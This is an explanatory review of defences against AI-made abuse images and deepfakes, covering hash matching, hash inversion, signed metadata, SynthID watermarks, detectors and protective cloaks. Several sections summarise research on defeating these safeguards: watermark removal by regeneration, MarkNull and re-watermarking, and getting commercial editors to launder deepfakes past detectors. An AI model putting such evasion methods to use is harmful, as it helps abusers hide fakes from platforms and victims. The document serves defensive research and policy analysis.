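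The results without the change before publication are more relevant to lists of abuse images, because those images are already circulating and no platform had a chance to make the change. With the noisy comparisons alone, white-box attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time and black-box attacks 18.0%, so most of the protection against black-box attacks disappears.

All these percentages measure empirical robustness, meaning resistance to the attacks that the researchers tried. A better attack might do more. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size, however cleverly chosen, can turn a match into a non-match. The size is

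R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the added noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1 and p is 99.87%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3 and R is about 0.3, which is close to the average that Sun and colleagues report.

That guarantee holds only for very small changes. R measures the total change to the picture (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the weakest attacks in the same study allowed a total change of 40, more than 130 times R. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.3 spread evenly over a 512 × 512 colour image shifts each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. Ordinary recompression changes an image more than that, and a generative edit changes it far more, so the guarantee doesn't extend to either.

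### Pictures that nobody has listed

Even a hash that no attacker could evade would detect only images already on the list. *CaseLinker* (2026), which presents software for comparing child exploitation cases, describes this as a basic limit of hash systems. This limit has become more serious because editing tools make it easy to create new images. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that face swaps, style transfer and inpainting (repainting part of a picture) all start from an existing image of a real person.

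Suppose someone uses the market photo to make 50 sexual images of the woman. The market photo is innocent and the 50 images are new, so none of them is on a list. If she finds three of the images and platforms list their hashes, those platforms can block further copies of the three, but the other 47 remain unlisted and the person can make more. A looser match limit doesn't help, because the hash of a picture with a new layout is about as far from the market photo's hash as an unrelated photo's would be. Listing the market photo would mostly catch innocent copies of it. Hash matching can still stop a known fake from spreading again, which is roughly what current US law requires of platforms. Mai and colleagues note that the law covers "known identical copies".

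Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EditTrack*, try to determine whether one picture was made from another, which a hash cannot show. Given an original and a suspicious image, their software writes an instruction describing the differences and has each of several candidate editors apply it to both pictures. If one of those editors made the suspicious image, its outputs should closely resemble that image, and the other editors' outputs should resemble it less. A classifier then uses 12 similarity scores per editor to decide whether the suspicious image came from the original. In tests with five editors and six datasets, this method clearly outperformed five existing ones.

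The approach suits an investigator or a victim who already has both pictures. For each pair, it needs two generative edits per candidate editor, or ten for five editors, so a platform could not use it to compare every upload with a long list of known images. It also covers only the editors on its candidate list.

### What a removal tool stores about the victim

A platform can block only images that someone has listed, so victims need a way to list an intimate picture without handing it over. Take It Down, a service run by NCMEC, accepts reports of sexual images taken of people under 18. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, inspected its website and confirmed that the service hashes images with PDQ. The person's device computes the hash and sends only that, and participating platforms compare it with their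 content. The service received 89,000 hashes in 2023. The website told users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash.

Hawkes and colleagues dispute this. They trained a generative model on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes, using a graphics card from 2015, and then gave it hashes of other portraits. The pictures it produced often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. They concluded that people should treat hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves.

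Hawkes and colleagues' own scores for PDQ are less alarming. On average, a reconstruction's PDQ hash matched 54.8% of the bits in the original's. They treat 50% agreement as recovering half of the image's features, but two unrelated pictures agree on about half their bits by chance. The best reconstruction agreed on 69.5%, but 78 bits still differed, so PDQ would not have matched it to the original. Scores under two other hashes were somewhat higher, at 59.9% and 65.6%, but the images were celebrity portraits, which have similar framing, so a generic face might have scored well too.

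Madden and colleagues ran their own reconstructions on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a varied set of everyday pictures. The reconstructions of the everyday pictures showed nothing meaningful. The reconstructed faces looked like faces, but the people were unrecognisable. They argue that the model mostly reproduces what the training pictures have in common.

The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. A PDQ hash reveals something about a picture's broad layout, so the website's promise was too strong. But the hash does not contain enough detail to restore a particular face, and a better generative model would only produce a made-up one. Neither team tested intimate images. If a list of hashes leaked, anyone who already had a picture could also compute its hash and learn whether someone had reported it.

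Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let platforms learn only which reported hashes match pictures they hold. They knew of no version suited to a service like Take It Down. Until one exists, they advise people to report an image only if it is already online or they have serious reason to think it soon will be. Someone being blackmailed with an image meets that condition, and the blackmailer already has the real picture.

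## Can editing hide that an image was made by AI?

The fake images of the woman from the market stall aren't on any list, but a platform could still label them or send them to a reviewer if it knew AI had made them. Signed metadata, an invisible watermark or a synthetic-image detector could reveal this. A determined person can usually get past any one of these, but some take much more effort than others. Deleting metadata takes no skill. Removing a good watermark takes a generative model and usually lowers image quality somewhat. Asking an AI editor to make the picture look more natural may be enough to get past a detector, but the editor may add its own watermark.

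### Signed metadata

With C2PA Content Credentials, the software that makes or edits an image records what it did, adds a cryptographic hash of the content, and signs both with a private key. Any later change to the image or the record invalidates the signature, so a forger without the key can't change "made by AI" to "taken with a camera" undetected.

However, the forger can delete the whole record, and the result then looks like the many pictures that never had one. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its own watermark, add that software often strips metadata by accident. A generative editor also writes a new file, so the old record survives only if the editor copies it across. A platform can therefore conclude very little from a missing record.

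Even when an image has a provenance record, the record can mislead. The record is stored in the file's metadata and a watermark is embedded in the pixels, so ordinary editing can separate them. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines images in which a valid signed record and a watermark indicate different origins. A platform that checks only one of them would miss the conflict.

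### How SynthID marks an image and finds the mark again

An invisible watermark needs an encoder, which adds the mark, and a detector, which looks for it. Google's SynthID-Image uses a neural network for each, and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by 2025. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one, so it works with any image generator. The detector, which Gowal and colleagues call the decoder, scores how likely each picture is to carry the mark.

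To train SynthID, Google had one network, the encoder, mark an image, then applied a random everyday change such as a crop or recompression. A second network, the decoder, had to tell the result from an unmarked image that had gone through the same kind of change. A limit on how much the mark could alter the image's appearance kept it from being obvious. The encoder can also hide a message in the image, such as which company's model made it. SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, fits 136 bits into a 512 × 512 image. A longer message or a fainter mark is harder to recover after the image has changed.

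Someone then has to decide how high a score counts as a watermark. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate, but the system also misses more of the marked pictures. Zhao and colleagues set their threshold by treating each bit read from an unmarked picture as a fair coin flip. Gowal and colleagues reject this shortcut because the bits usually don't behave like fair coins. They compare each new picture with a set of pictures known to be unmarked:

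p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

The system computes p = (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of unmarked pictures in a comparison set and k is the number of those that score at least as high as the new picture. If n is 9,999 and k is 4, then p is 0.0005. If the system calls a picture marked only when p is 0.001 or less, its false positive rate stays at or below 0.1%, provided the set resembles the pictures it will meet in use. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a system that allows one false alarm in a million needs about a million unmarked pictures for comparison. A large platform has reason to want such a low rate, because at 0.1% it would wrongly label about 100,000 of every 100 million unmarked uploads.

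Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photos, using 30 changes that a phone or social media app might make. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found the watermark in 99.98% of the altered photos when the strength of each change was random, and in 99.72% when every change was at its strongest. The next best system, Meta's WAM, detected 90.62% and 83.37%. These are excellent results for ordinary edits, but regeneration is a different kind of change.

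### What Google expected attackers to do

Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove the watermark and others who want to forge it, for instance to make a genuine photo look AI-generated. They classify attackers by what they have access to. An attacker might have the weights of the encoder and decoder networks, or only be able to send queries. An attacker might also have both the marked and unmarked versions of an image, which makes removal much easier. Google can prevent most of this access by running both networks on its own servers.

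Gowal and colleagues list regeneration among the tools an attacker might use. They claim only that SynthID withstands weak off-the-shelf regeneration, such as a pass through an autoencoder. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make black-box attacks too expensive to run at scale.

They also point out that Google can retrain the decoder whenever a new attack appears, but nobody can strengthen the mark in a picture that is already in circulation. Retraining helps only if the attack leaves a weakened trace of the mark for the decoder to find.

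### A limit on every possible detector

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues, which holds for any detector, compares a picture with its marked copy. The total distance between the two, Δ, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attacker passes the marked copy through an encoder and adds random noise of strength σ to the result. The encoder may shrink the distance between the two versions by some factor L, because it discards fine detail. What matters is the size of the watermark that remains, relative to the noise:

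μ = L·Δ / σ

If TPR is the share of regenerated marked pictures that a detector still finds, and FPR is its false positive rate, then

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

As in the guarantee for hashes, Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations, and Φ turns it back. At a false positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ gives −2.33. If μ is 1, the sum is −1.33, and Φ converts this to about 9%. So even a perfect detector would find at most 9% of the marked pictures. The ceiling rises quickly with μ:

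| μ | Most that any detector can find, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

In the theorem's proof, once the noise is added, the detector has to tell apart two overlapping bell curves, one for the plain picture and one for the marked copy, with peaks μ standard deviations apart. When the peaks are close, no rule can separate them well. The generative model then rebuilds a picture from the noisy version alone, so it can't bring back anything the noise has hidden.

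When μ is large, the theorem is nearly useless, because a ceiling of 99.6% rules out almost nothing. Large values of μ are also easy to reach. A watermark that shifts each of the 786,432 values in a 512 × 512 colour picture by one brightness level has a Δ of about 887. An attacker who added noise directly to the pixels would need a σ of about 887 levels to bring μ down to 1, which is more than three times the whole brightness range of 255.

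Working in the latent code helps the attacker only if the encoder has already discarded almost all of the mark. If the attacker adds moderate noise (ᾱ_t = 0.81) to a code of 65,536 numbers with a typical size of about 1, then for μ to be 1, the mark can change each number by only about 0.002.

Attacks often succeed even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem has to allow for a detector that has the unmarked original and makes exactly the right comparison. A real detector has to find the mark from one picture alone. In experiments, Zhao and colleagues removed 98% of the marks left by RivaGAN, a fairly robust scheme, while keeping the typical pixel error to about 8 levels or less. The theorem therefore guarantees removal when μ is small, but experiments are needed to tell whether it works when μ is large.

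Watermarks that change a picture's layout fall outside the guarantee for the same reason. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so the marked and unmarked pictures may have the stall or the awning in different places. If the two pictures differ by a typical 50 levels per value, Δ is about 44,000, and noise strong enough to bring μ down to 1 would also wipe out the scene. Such watermarks may still be removable, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

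### Is a strong watermark impossible?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general argument. It defines a watermark as strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without badly damaging the output, and as weak if it only has to survive a specified set of changes. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can check whether an altered output is still good and can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality.

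One is a quality oracle, which is any means of judging whether a candidate answers the original prompt as well as the marked output does. The watermarked model might serve as its own judge, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. The other is a perturbation oracle, which makes small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality. Repeated changes must also be able to reach the whole range of good answers, not just close variants of the first.

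An attacker can try to remove a watermark by repeatedly making small changes to the image and keeping only those that preserve its quality. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small fraction of all the good images for a given prompt, since otherwise it would often flag unwatermarked ones. After enough changes, the image is close to a random pick from those good images, so the detector probably won't flag it. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or which watermark the model uses.

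Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tested watermark removal mostly on text. Average detection scores for three language-model watermarks fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations to 0.7–1.6, below the usual cut-off of 1.645. They also report removing two image watermarks with little loss of quality. They expect the balance to keep shifting towards attackers, because better models can better judge the quality of altered outputs.

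How far the proof applies to images depends on what the attacker wants, because its attack doesn't try to preserve the meaning of the output. Someone who needs any convincing picture of a flooded street can accept a different street, but someone spreading a fake of one particular woman needs her face in that scene, so far fewer pictures are acceptable. A mark tied to something that every acceptable version shares, such as the layout, could then survive, because the attack's small changes would never produce an acceptable version without the mark. The argument is convincing for most current watermarks, which sit in details that can vary freely, such as texture and grain.

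Fingerprinting may still identify an AI-generated image after it has been edited. Gowal and colleagues describe a system in which a company stores a compact description of every image it generates and later searches for close matches. A light regeneration of a fake keeps its subject and setting, so it would probably still match. Storage costs and false matches increase with the number of stored images, so the researchers suggest deleting the descriptions after a time and using the search alongside a watermark. The approach also works only for hosted models, since nobody keeps records of the images people generate on their own computers.

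Zhang, Edelman and colleagues note that even a weak watermark can help keep AI-generated images out of training data and make misuse harder. Most people who repost an AI-generated picture aren't trying to hide its origin, so SynthID's near-perfect score on everyday changes is the relevant result for them.

### MarkNull and SynthID

In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on image watermarks that uses a public diffusion model and needs no access to the watermark's encoder or detector. They tested it on nine watermarking schemes, with 100 images for each. For the eight schemes that hide a message, the detectors read an average of 99.8% of the bits correctly before the attack and 53.1% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two simpler regeneration attacks left about 80% of the bits readable. For the ninth scheme, Tree-Ring, which hides no message, detection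 at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 100% to 43%.

The average of 53.1% makes the watermarks look a little more thoroughly erased than they were, because it combines results above and below the 50% expected by chance. For VINE, one of the eight schemes, the detector still read 65% of the bits correctly. In a 100-bit message, that is three standard deviations above chance, which is enough to detect the mark at a 1% false positive rate. For two other schemes, accuracy fell to about 42%. Cao and colleagues point out, in discussing video watermarks, that accuracy far below 50% means the attack has flipped bits that the owner could flip back. Accuracy was typically about 7 points from chance, not the 3 points implied by the average.

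They then attacked 20 SynthID-marked images from Google's Imagen 3 and used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check for the mark. Passing the images through an autoencoder removed none of the marks, which is consistent with the claim by Gowal and colleagues. MarkNull, a faster version of it, and six older attacks all evaded detection on all 20 images.

The test used only 20 images, and an attack with a true success rate of 86% would still succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time. But eight different attacks succeeded on every image, so the way Gemini reports its results is a bigger concern than chance. Gemini returns a verdict with no score and no stated false positive rate, so the test can't distinguish a watermark that has disappeared from one that has dropped just below Google's threshold. Google might be able to detect a weakened watermark by updating its decoder. The test does show that in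 2026, an attack run on ordinary hardware could cause Gemini to give the wrong answer to someone checking a picture.

The damage to the pictures was moderate. At a mild setting that still evaded detection every time, the LPIPS score was 0.12 and the typical pixel error was about 14 levels, the same as from the older Stable Diffusion autoencoder alone. Few viewers would notice the damage without the original beside it.

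### A second watermark on top of the first

Adding and removing a watermark are similar tasks, since both change an image too slightly to see but enough to shift a detector's score. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) concluded that software for adding watermarks should also be good at destroying them. They tested this attack on eight watermarking schemes, not including SynthID, and compared it with regeneration at a strength that did no more visible damage. The table gives the share of watermarked photos that the original detector still found, at a false positive rate of 1%.

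| Watermark | Found after regeneration | Found after re-watermarking |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 8% | 3% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 4% |
| Video Seal | 26% | 5% |
| StegaStamp | 98% | 22% |
| Tree-Ring | 96% | 28% |
| ZoDiac | 98% | 46% |
| WAM | 35% | 86% |
| RoSteALS | 100% | 99% |

Only RoSteALS did well against both attacks, but re-watermarking damaged its message. The detector read only 75% of the bits correctly, and error correction in schemes of this kind usually fails below about 90%. The owner could therefore tell that the picture was marked but not whose mark it was. That is enough for a platform that only wants to add an "AI-generated" label, but not for an investigator trying to trace the picture to an account.

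The attack works better if the attacker knows which watermarking scheme is in use. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the scheme from the picture alone, and it was right for 95% of pictures like those it had trained on and 88% of pictures from a different collection. It also wrongly labelled about a third of the unmarked pictures in the second collection as marked, but this mistake only leads an attacker to take an unnecessary extra step. The classifier's success suggests that many watermarks leave a pattern that someone without the key can recognise.

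Someone who re-watermarks an image to hide its AI origin leaves a new mark that software can read. A detector that looks for one owner's message would miss the new mark, but one that looks for any mark of that type might still detect it. SynthID, for example, checks whether a mark is present separately from reading its message. Re-watermarking therefore seems more useful for disputing ownership than for passing an image off as a photograph.

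Pleimling and colleagues used ordinary image-to-image models mainly against cloaks, but found that they also remove some watermarks.

### Asking an editor to make a deepfake look natural

Developers train a synthetic-image detector on real and artificial pictures, and it learns the unintended traces that distinguish them. Some detectors look for deepfakes, which are faces that software has swapped or altered, using signs such as an unnatural edge where the new face meets the old head. Others look for pictures that a model generated from scratch. Both kinds depend on the traces staying the same, but a generative editor replaces them with its own.

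Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, took 100 deepfakes from a standard research collection, 20 from each of five face-manipulation methods. They asked commercial and open-weight image editors to make each picture more realistic while keeping the person the same. The requests did not mention detectors, and the services treated them as ordinary retouching.

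Kim and colleagues then ran three deepfake detectors, one in three versions, and three detectors of AI-generated images. They set each detector's threshold using 1,000 real portraits, once so that it wrongly flagged 1% of them and once 10%. The table shows the share of pictures the detectors flagged before and after editing with requests tailored to each picture.

| Detector | Real photos wrongly flagged | Original deepfakes | After ChatGPT | After Gemini |
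|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors, average | 1% | 66% | 1% | 0% |
| Deepfake detectors, average | 10% | 82% | 22% | 3% |
| AI-image detectors, average | 1% | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| Hive's AI-image detector | 1% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Hive's AI-image detector | 10% | 18% | 93% | 73% |

Part of the drop from 66% to almost nothing is unsurprising, because the deepfakes came from older methods whose flaws the detectors had learned to spot, and ChatGPT and Gemini drew new pictures without those flaws. Regeneration alone did not cause such a large drop, at least with open-weight editors. When the Qwen editors only reproduced the pictures, the deepfake detectors still flagged 57% to 58% of them. That rate fell to 21% to 22% when the prompt included even a brief request for a realistic photograph.

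The results for AI-image detectors are more worrying, because these detectors should catch edited deepfakes. At the strict threshold, they flagged about one in ten. Hive's commercial detector did far better at the looser threshold, so it gave most of the pictures suspicious scores, but rarely scores high enough to be flagged at the strict one. A platform that adopted the looser threshold would wrongly flag 10 million of every 100 million real photos. The strict threshold is also imprecise, because it depends on the ten highest-scoring portraits out of 1,000.

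The result was similar for pictures without faces. Kim and colleagues edited AI-generated pictures of general subjects and found that Hive's detection rate at the strict threshold fell from 83% to between 14% and 41%, depending on the editor and the request. At the looser threshold, it fell only from 94% to between 83% and 90%.

The test of whether the person was still recognisable used a face-comparison service from Amazon. Pictures edited with Gemini or Flux, another commercial editor, usually matched the original deepfake. ChatGPT's edits matched less often because it tended to redraw the face. The service compared each edited picture with the deepfake rather than a photo of the real person, so the test shows how well editing preserved the likeness, but not how good the likeness was to begin with.

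General-purpose AI models can also act as detectors. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six of them on 50 real portraits and 350 AI-generated ones from seven generators. When choosing the fake from a pair, GPT-5.2 was right 82.5% of the time on average and up to 97.9% for some generators. A platform has a harder task, because it sees one picture at a time and has no guarantee that half are fake. Gemini's accuracy was 10% lower on pictures with an invisible SynthID watermark than on clean ones. The sample was small, but Salamon and colleagues suggest that adding the watermark may smooth away some of the flaws the model looks for. If so, watermarking slightly weakens the check a platform would rely on when it can't read the watermark.

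### What a platform can still use

A company that hosts an image editor can watermark every image the editor produces. Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Google was watermarking all its AI-generated imagery. The Gemini edits that fooled every deepfake detector in the study by Kim and colleagues therefore probably carried Google's watermark, SynthID, though Kim and colleagues did not check. A platform that could run Google's decoder might have caught many of those edits, and an attacker would have had to remove the new watermark as well. This protection depends on every major company watermarking its images and on platforms being able to read the watermarks. In 2025 Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers, and OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for images but, according to Gowal and colleagues, had not released it.

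Watermarks don't help with open-weight editors, because a user who runs one at home can leave out the marking step. In this study, though, pictures from these editors were easier to detect. After the most detailed request, Hive's AI-image detector, at its strict threshold, flagged 96% of the pictures edited with the older Qwen model and 80% of those edited with the newer one, compared with 15% for ChatGPT and 3% for Gemini. As of these tests, detectors could therefore be used for open-weight editors, and watermarks for the hosted editors' pictures that detectors missed. That may change as open-weight models become more realistic.

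Kim and colleagues did not retrain the detectors they tested, but developers could. Hive's results suggest that retraining would help, because most of the edited pictures already scored higher than 90% of real photos, so there was still a difference for the detector to learn. Some of the open-source deepfake detectors flagged none of the edited pictures even at the looser threshold, so they would have to learn new signs from scratch. Retraining can also cause more false alarms, as it did when Li and colleagues retrained a model to find hidden text, and it can cover only the editors that exist at the time.

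Whether the loss of quality protects anyone depends on what the picture is for. A photographer's customer may reject a copy with softened detail. A fake news photo only has to look plausible, because the public has no original to compare it with, and the edits in the study by Kim and colleagues made the deepfakes look better. Repeated editing can still make a fake fail, because each pass may change the face, as happened with ChatGPT, until it no longer resembles the target.

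Removing a watermark can also leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) covers five public attacks and argues that forensic examination may still distinguish a picture without its watermark from an untouched one. Cao and colleagues tested this idea on their own attack, MarkNull. They rebuilt each picture with a diffusion model and measured how much it changed, expecting pictures with a removed watermark to change more. This caught more than 90% of the attacked pictures with few false alarms for one watermarking scheme, but for others the scores of attacked and untouched pictures overlapped, especially with the faster version of the attack. The researchers compared attacked pictures only with other AI-generated ones, but a platform would also need to know how often the test wrongly flags ordinary photographs, many of which a phone's software has already enhanced.

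## How do protective perturbations stop an editor from using a photo?

Hashes, classifiers and watermarks matter only after someone has made a fake. A protective perturbation, or cloak, is meant to make the edit itself fail. In one of the best recent tests, a faint cloak cut the share of successful edits from 81% to 3%. That figure applies when the attacker uses the editor the owner planned for, or a closely related one, and nobody has compressed or resized the photo first.

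### Searching for a change of a few levels

Most cloaks come from the same kind of search. The owner's software looks for a change δ to the photo x that solves

minimise L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is a loss, a number that gets smaller as the editor does worse, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The methods differ mainly in their choice of L.

The usual search method, projected gradient descent, resembles training a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. At each step, the software calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce L. It moves every value a fixed amount in that direction, then returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit. With ε = 4/255 and a step of 2 levels, a value that starts at 120 can rise to 122 and then 124, but no further. VETO repeats this 100 times, and some other cloaks take 800 steps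 or more. Calculating the direction requires white-box access to the editor or to a substitute model.

### Giving the editor a bad compressed copy

PhotoGuard and EditShield target the latent code that the editor's encoder makes from the photo. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard with the loss

L = ‖E(x + δ) − E(grey)‖²

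where E is the encoder and "grey" is a plain grey image. When L is small, the photo still looks normal to a person, but its code is close to that of a grey square. *EditShield* (2023), which was designed for editors that follow written instructions, needs no target image. It pushes the code as far as it can from the code of the clean photo.

An editor can still follow the instruction when the photo's code is ruined. When Salman and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn such a photo, of two men watching tennis, into a wedding picture, the men still ended up in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. A stronger version of PhotoGuard applies the loss to the finished edit instead of the code, which disrupts the effect of the instruction too. Working backwards through all the denoising steps ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card, so Salman and colleagues used only a few of them.

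One test compared 60 edits of cloaked photos with edits of the same photos without cloaks, using a similarity score on which identical images get 1. The average was 0.58 for the encoder version of the cloak and 0.50 for a stronger version. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75, so a cloak's effect depends on the pattern of its pixel changes as well as their size. The score measures only how much the edits differ, and a different edit can still fool people.

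Such cloaks can work against the newer editors that read the source photo as reference tokens, although Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) called them useless there in *DeContext as Defense*. When Grebe and colleagues recomputed both cloaks for the encoder of FLUX.2, edits that place the subject in a new scene succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time, compared with 83% for unprotected photos. But the cloaks had to be much more visible than VETO's to achieve this.

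The same method can do far worse on another editor. *Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) computed PhotoGuard perturbations for FLUX.1 Kontext, and the editor's success rate on portraits fell only from 82% to 78%. This version of PhotoGuard took smaller and smaller steps and changed the photos less, which may explain part of the gap. Protection depends on the editor and on how hard the software searches for a perturbation, so a cloak's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

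### Spoiling what a model learns from a photo

Researchers built Glaze, Mist, Nightshade and Anti-DreamBooth to counter a different misuse, in which someone trains a model on the pictures. DreamBooth can teach an image generator what a particular person looks like from a handful of photos. Shen, Cui and Yang used four photos per person when they tested it.

Glaze alters an artwork so that a model trained on it learns a different style from the one people see. Mist also protects artists against imitation. Anti-DreamBooth alters photos of a person so that a model trained on them produces distorted pictures of that person. Nightshade, which is closer to sabotage, makes a picture of a dog register as a cat, for example, so that a model trained on enough of these pictures draws the wrong animal.

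Perturbations that protect photos from being used to fine-tune a model have to keep working as the attacker's training changes the model's weights. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between training its own copy of the model on the photos and updating the perturbation against that copy. The owner also has to perturb most of the photos an attacker could find, since the attacker can train on the others.

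An editor such as FLUX.2 needs one photo and no training, so corrupting training doesn't stop it. Some cloaks that corrupt training also have a second effect, though. *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes Mist as an attack on both the encoder and the denoising, which is why people also use it against editing. Mist did little in *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which tested three older editors with instructions that asked for sexual or violent content. Such content appeared in 43% of InstructPix2Pix's edits with Mist, compared with 49% without it. On HQ-Edit, the share rose from 47% without Mist to 51% with it.

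### Scattering the editor's attention

In newer editors, a protective perturbation can also target the model's attention to the source photo. For each output token, the model assigns attention weights that sum to 1 across all the tokens available to it, including those from the instruction, the unfinished output and the source photo.

Shen, Cui and Yang first tried a standard attack on FLUX.1 Kontext that made the model's predictions as wrong as possible. It caused some blur and odd lighting, but the face stayed clear. When they manually blocked attention from the output to the source photo, the model generated an image from the text alone. Their perturbation, DeContext, tries to get the same result by changing the photo's pixels to minimise the share of attention that output tokens give to the source. The owner can't know the attacker's instruction, so each step of the optimisation uses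 one picked at random from a list of 60. In tests on portraits, face-recognition accuracy fell by more than 70%.

VETO instead makes this attention unselective by maximising

H(output → source) + H(source → output), where H = −Σ A log A

A is the attention weight that one token gives another, and each sum runs over all pairs of tokens in that direction. H, the entropy, is high when the weights are spread evenly. Suppose an output token gives 40% of its attention to a source with only four tokens. If the weights are 0.37, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the model is using almost entirely one part of the photo, perhaps the eyes, and H is 0.51. If each weight is 0.1, it is using a blend of the whole photo, and H is 0.92. Cutting the attention to a quarter in the first case, as DeContext might, would leave weights of 0.0925, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0025, so the little information that gets through would still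 come almost entirely from that one part.

The search doesn't need the future instruction because any edit that reuses the subject depends on this lookup, whether the instruction asks for a hat or a new background. Grebe and colleagues run the search with an empty instruction. They also need something to stand in for the unfinished output, and they use a noisy copy of the photo itself:

(1 − t)·E(x + δ) + t·η

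where t is the noise level and η is random noise. This resembles the partly finished picture in a real edit better than the pure noise that DeContext uses. When they replaced VETO's objective with DeContext's and kept everything else the same, the success rate rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and by 19 on FIBO-Edit, a smaller open-weight editor.

### VetoBench

Grebe and colleagues tested the cloaks on VetoBench, a set of 300 editing tasks. A third are harmless, a third would damage a person's reputation, and a third involve graphic violence. Half of each group changes something within the original scene, and the other half puts the subject in a new one. The source images are AI-generated, to avoid using real people. Two of the researchers reviewed more than 1,000 candidate tasks and kept only those they both approved.

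For each cloak and editor, Grebe and colleagues chose the budget that best balanced protection and distortion over the whole benchmark. The table gives the results for the 150 new-scene tasks, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Cloak | FLUX.2: ε × 255 | Edits that succeeded | LPIPS | FIBO-Edit: ε × 255 | Edits that succeeded | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0 |
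| PhotoGuard | 12 | 6% | 0.22 | 32 | 28% | 0.37 |
| EditShield | 8 | 5% | 0.16 | 32 | 25% | 0.51 |
| DeContext | 32 | 42% | 0.21 | 16 | 25% | 0.23 |
| VETO | 4 | 6% | 0.05 | 12 | 15% | 0.24 |

On FLUX.2, VETO protects about as well as the encoder cloaks with much less visible damage. On FIBO-Edit, it protects better than the other methods in new scenes but needs a stronger perturbation, and it only ties with DeContext for edits within the original scene. FIBO-Edit also works from a written description of the source, which may give it another way to recover details.

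The comparison is unfair to DeContext in one respect, because the researchers gave it 100 search steps and its developers use 800. On a sample of 30 tasks, the longer search cut FLUX.2's success rate against DeContext from 47% to 13% at ε = 12/255, with an LPIPS of 0.21. VETO still did better, reaching 7% with an LPIPS of 0.04 after 100 steps. It took about 70 seconds per image, while the longer DeContext search took more than 22 minutes.

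Ten people who didn't know which cloak was in use also rated 9,000 outputs from VetoBench and two other benchmarks. Their results for VETO on FLUX.2 were within a percentage point of Gemini's on each benchmark. They were more lenient on FIBO-Edit, accepting 13% of VETO's edits within the original scene, compared with 5% for Gemini. In a second study, five raters judged the same 300 outputs, and pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time on average.

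The second study also recorded why edits failed, since an edit that fails only because of visible flaws might still show a recognisable person. In 95% of ratings for VETO on FLUX.2, the edit had a problem other than visual flaws, such as a missing edit, a changed identity or another unrequested change. Not all of these problems would hide the person's identity. Grebe and colleagues also tried 40 real photos, and the success rate of edits fell from 75% to 2.5% (one edit).

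### After a crop or a recompression

Photos are usually altered before they reach an attacker. Grebe and colleagues processed the cloaked VetoBench images in several ways before giving them to FLUX.2. The table shows how often the edits then succeeded, as a percentage of the rate for uncloaked images processed in the same way. A value of 100% means the cloak had no effect. The two right-hand columns are for a hardened version of VETO.

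| Processing before the edit | VETO, ε = 4/255 | Hardened, ε = 8/255 | Hardened, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Crop | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| Resize | 93% | 9% | 2% |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| Compression and resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| Purification with GridPure | 98% | 94% | 53% |
| Distortion of the photo (LPIPS) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The faint perturbation that produced the main result stops working after almost any ordinary processing. Social media platforms usually compress and resize uploads, so a photo saved from one would probably have little protection left.

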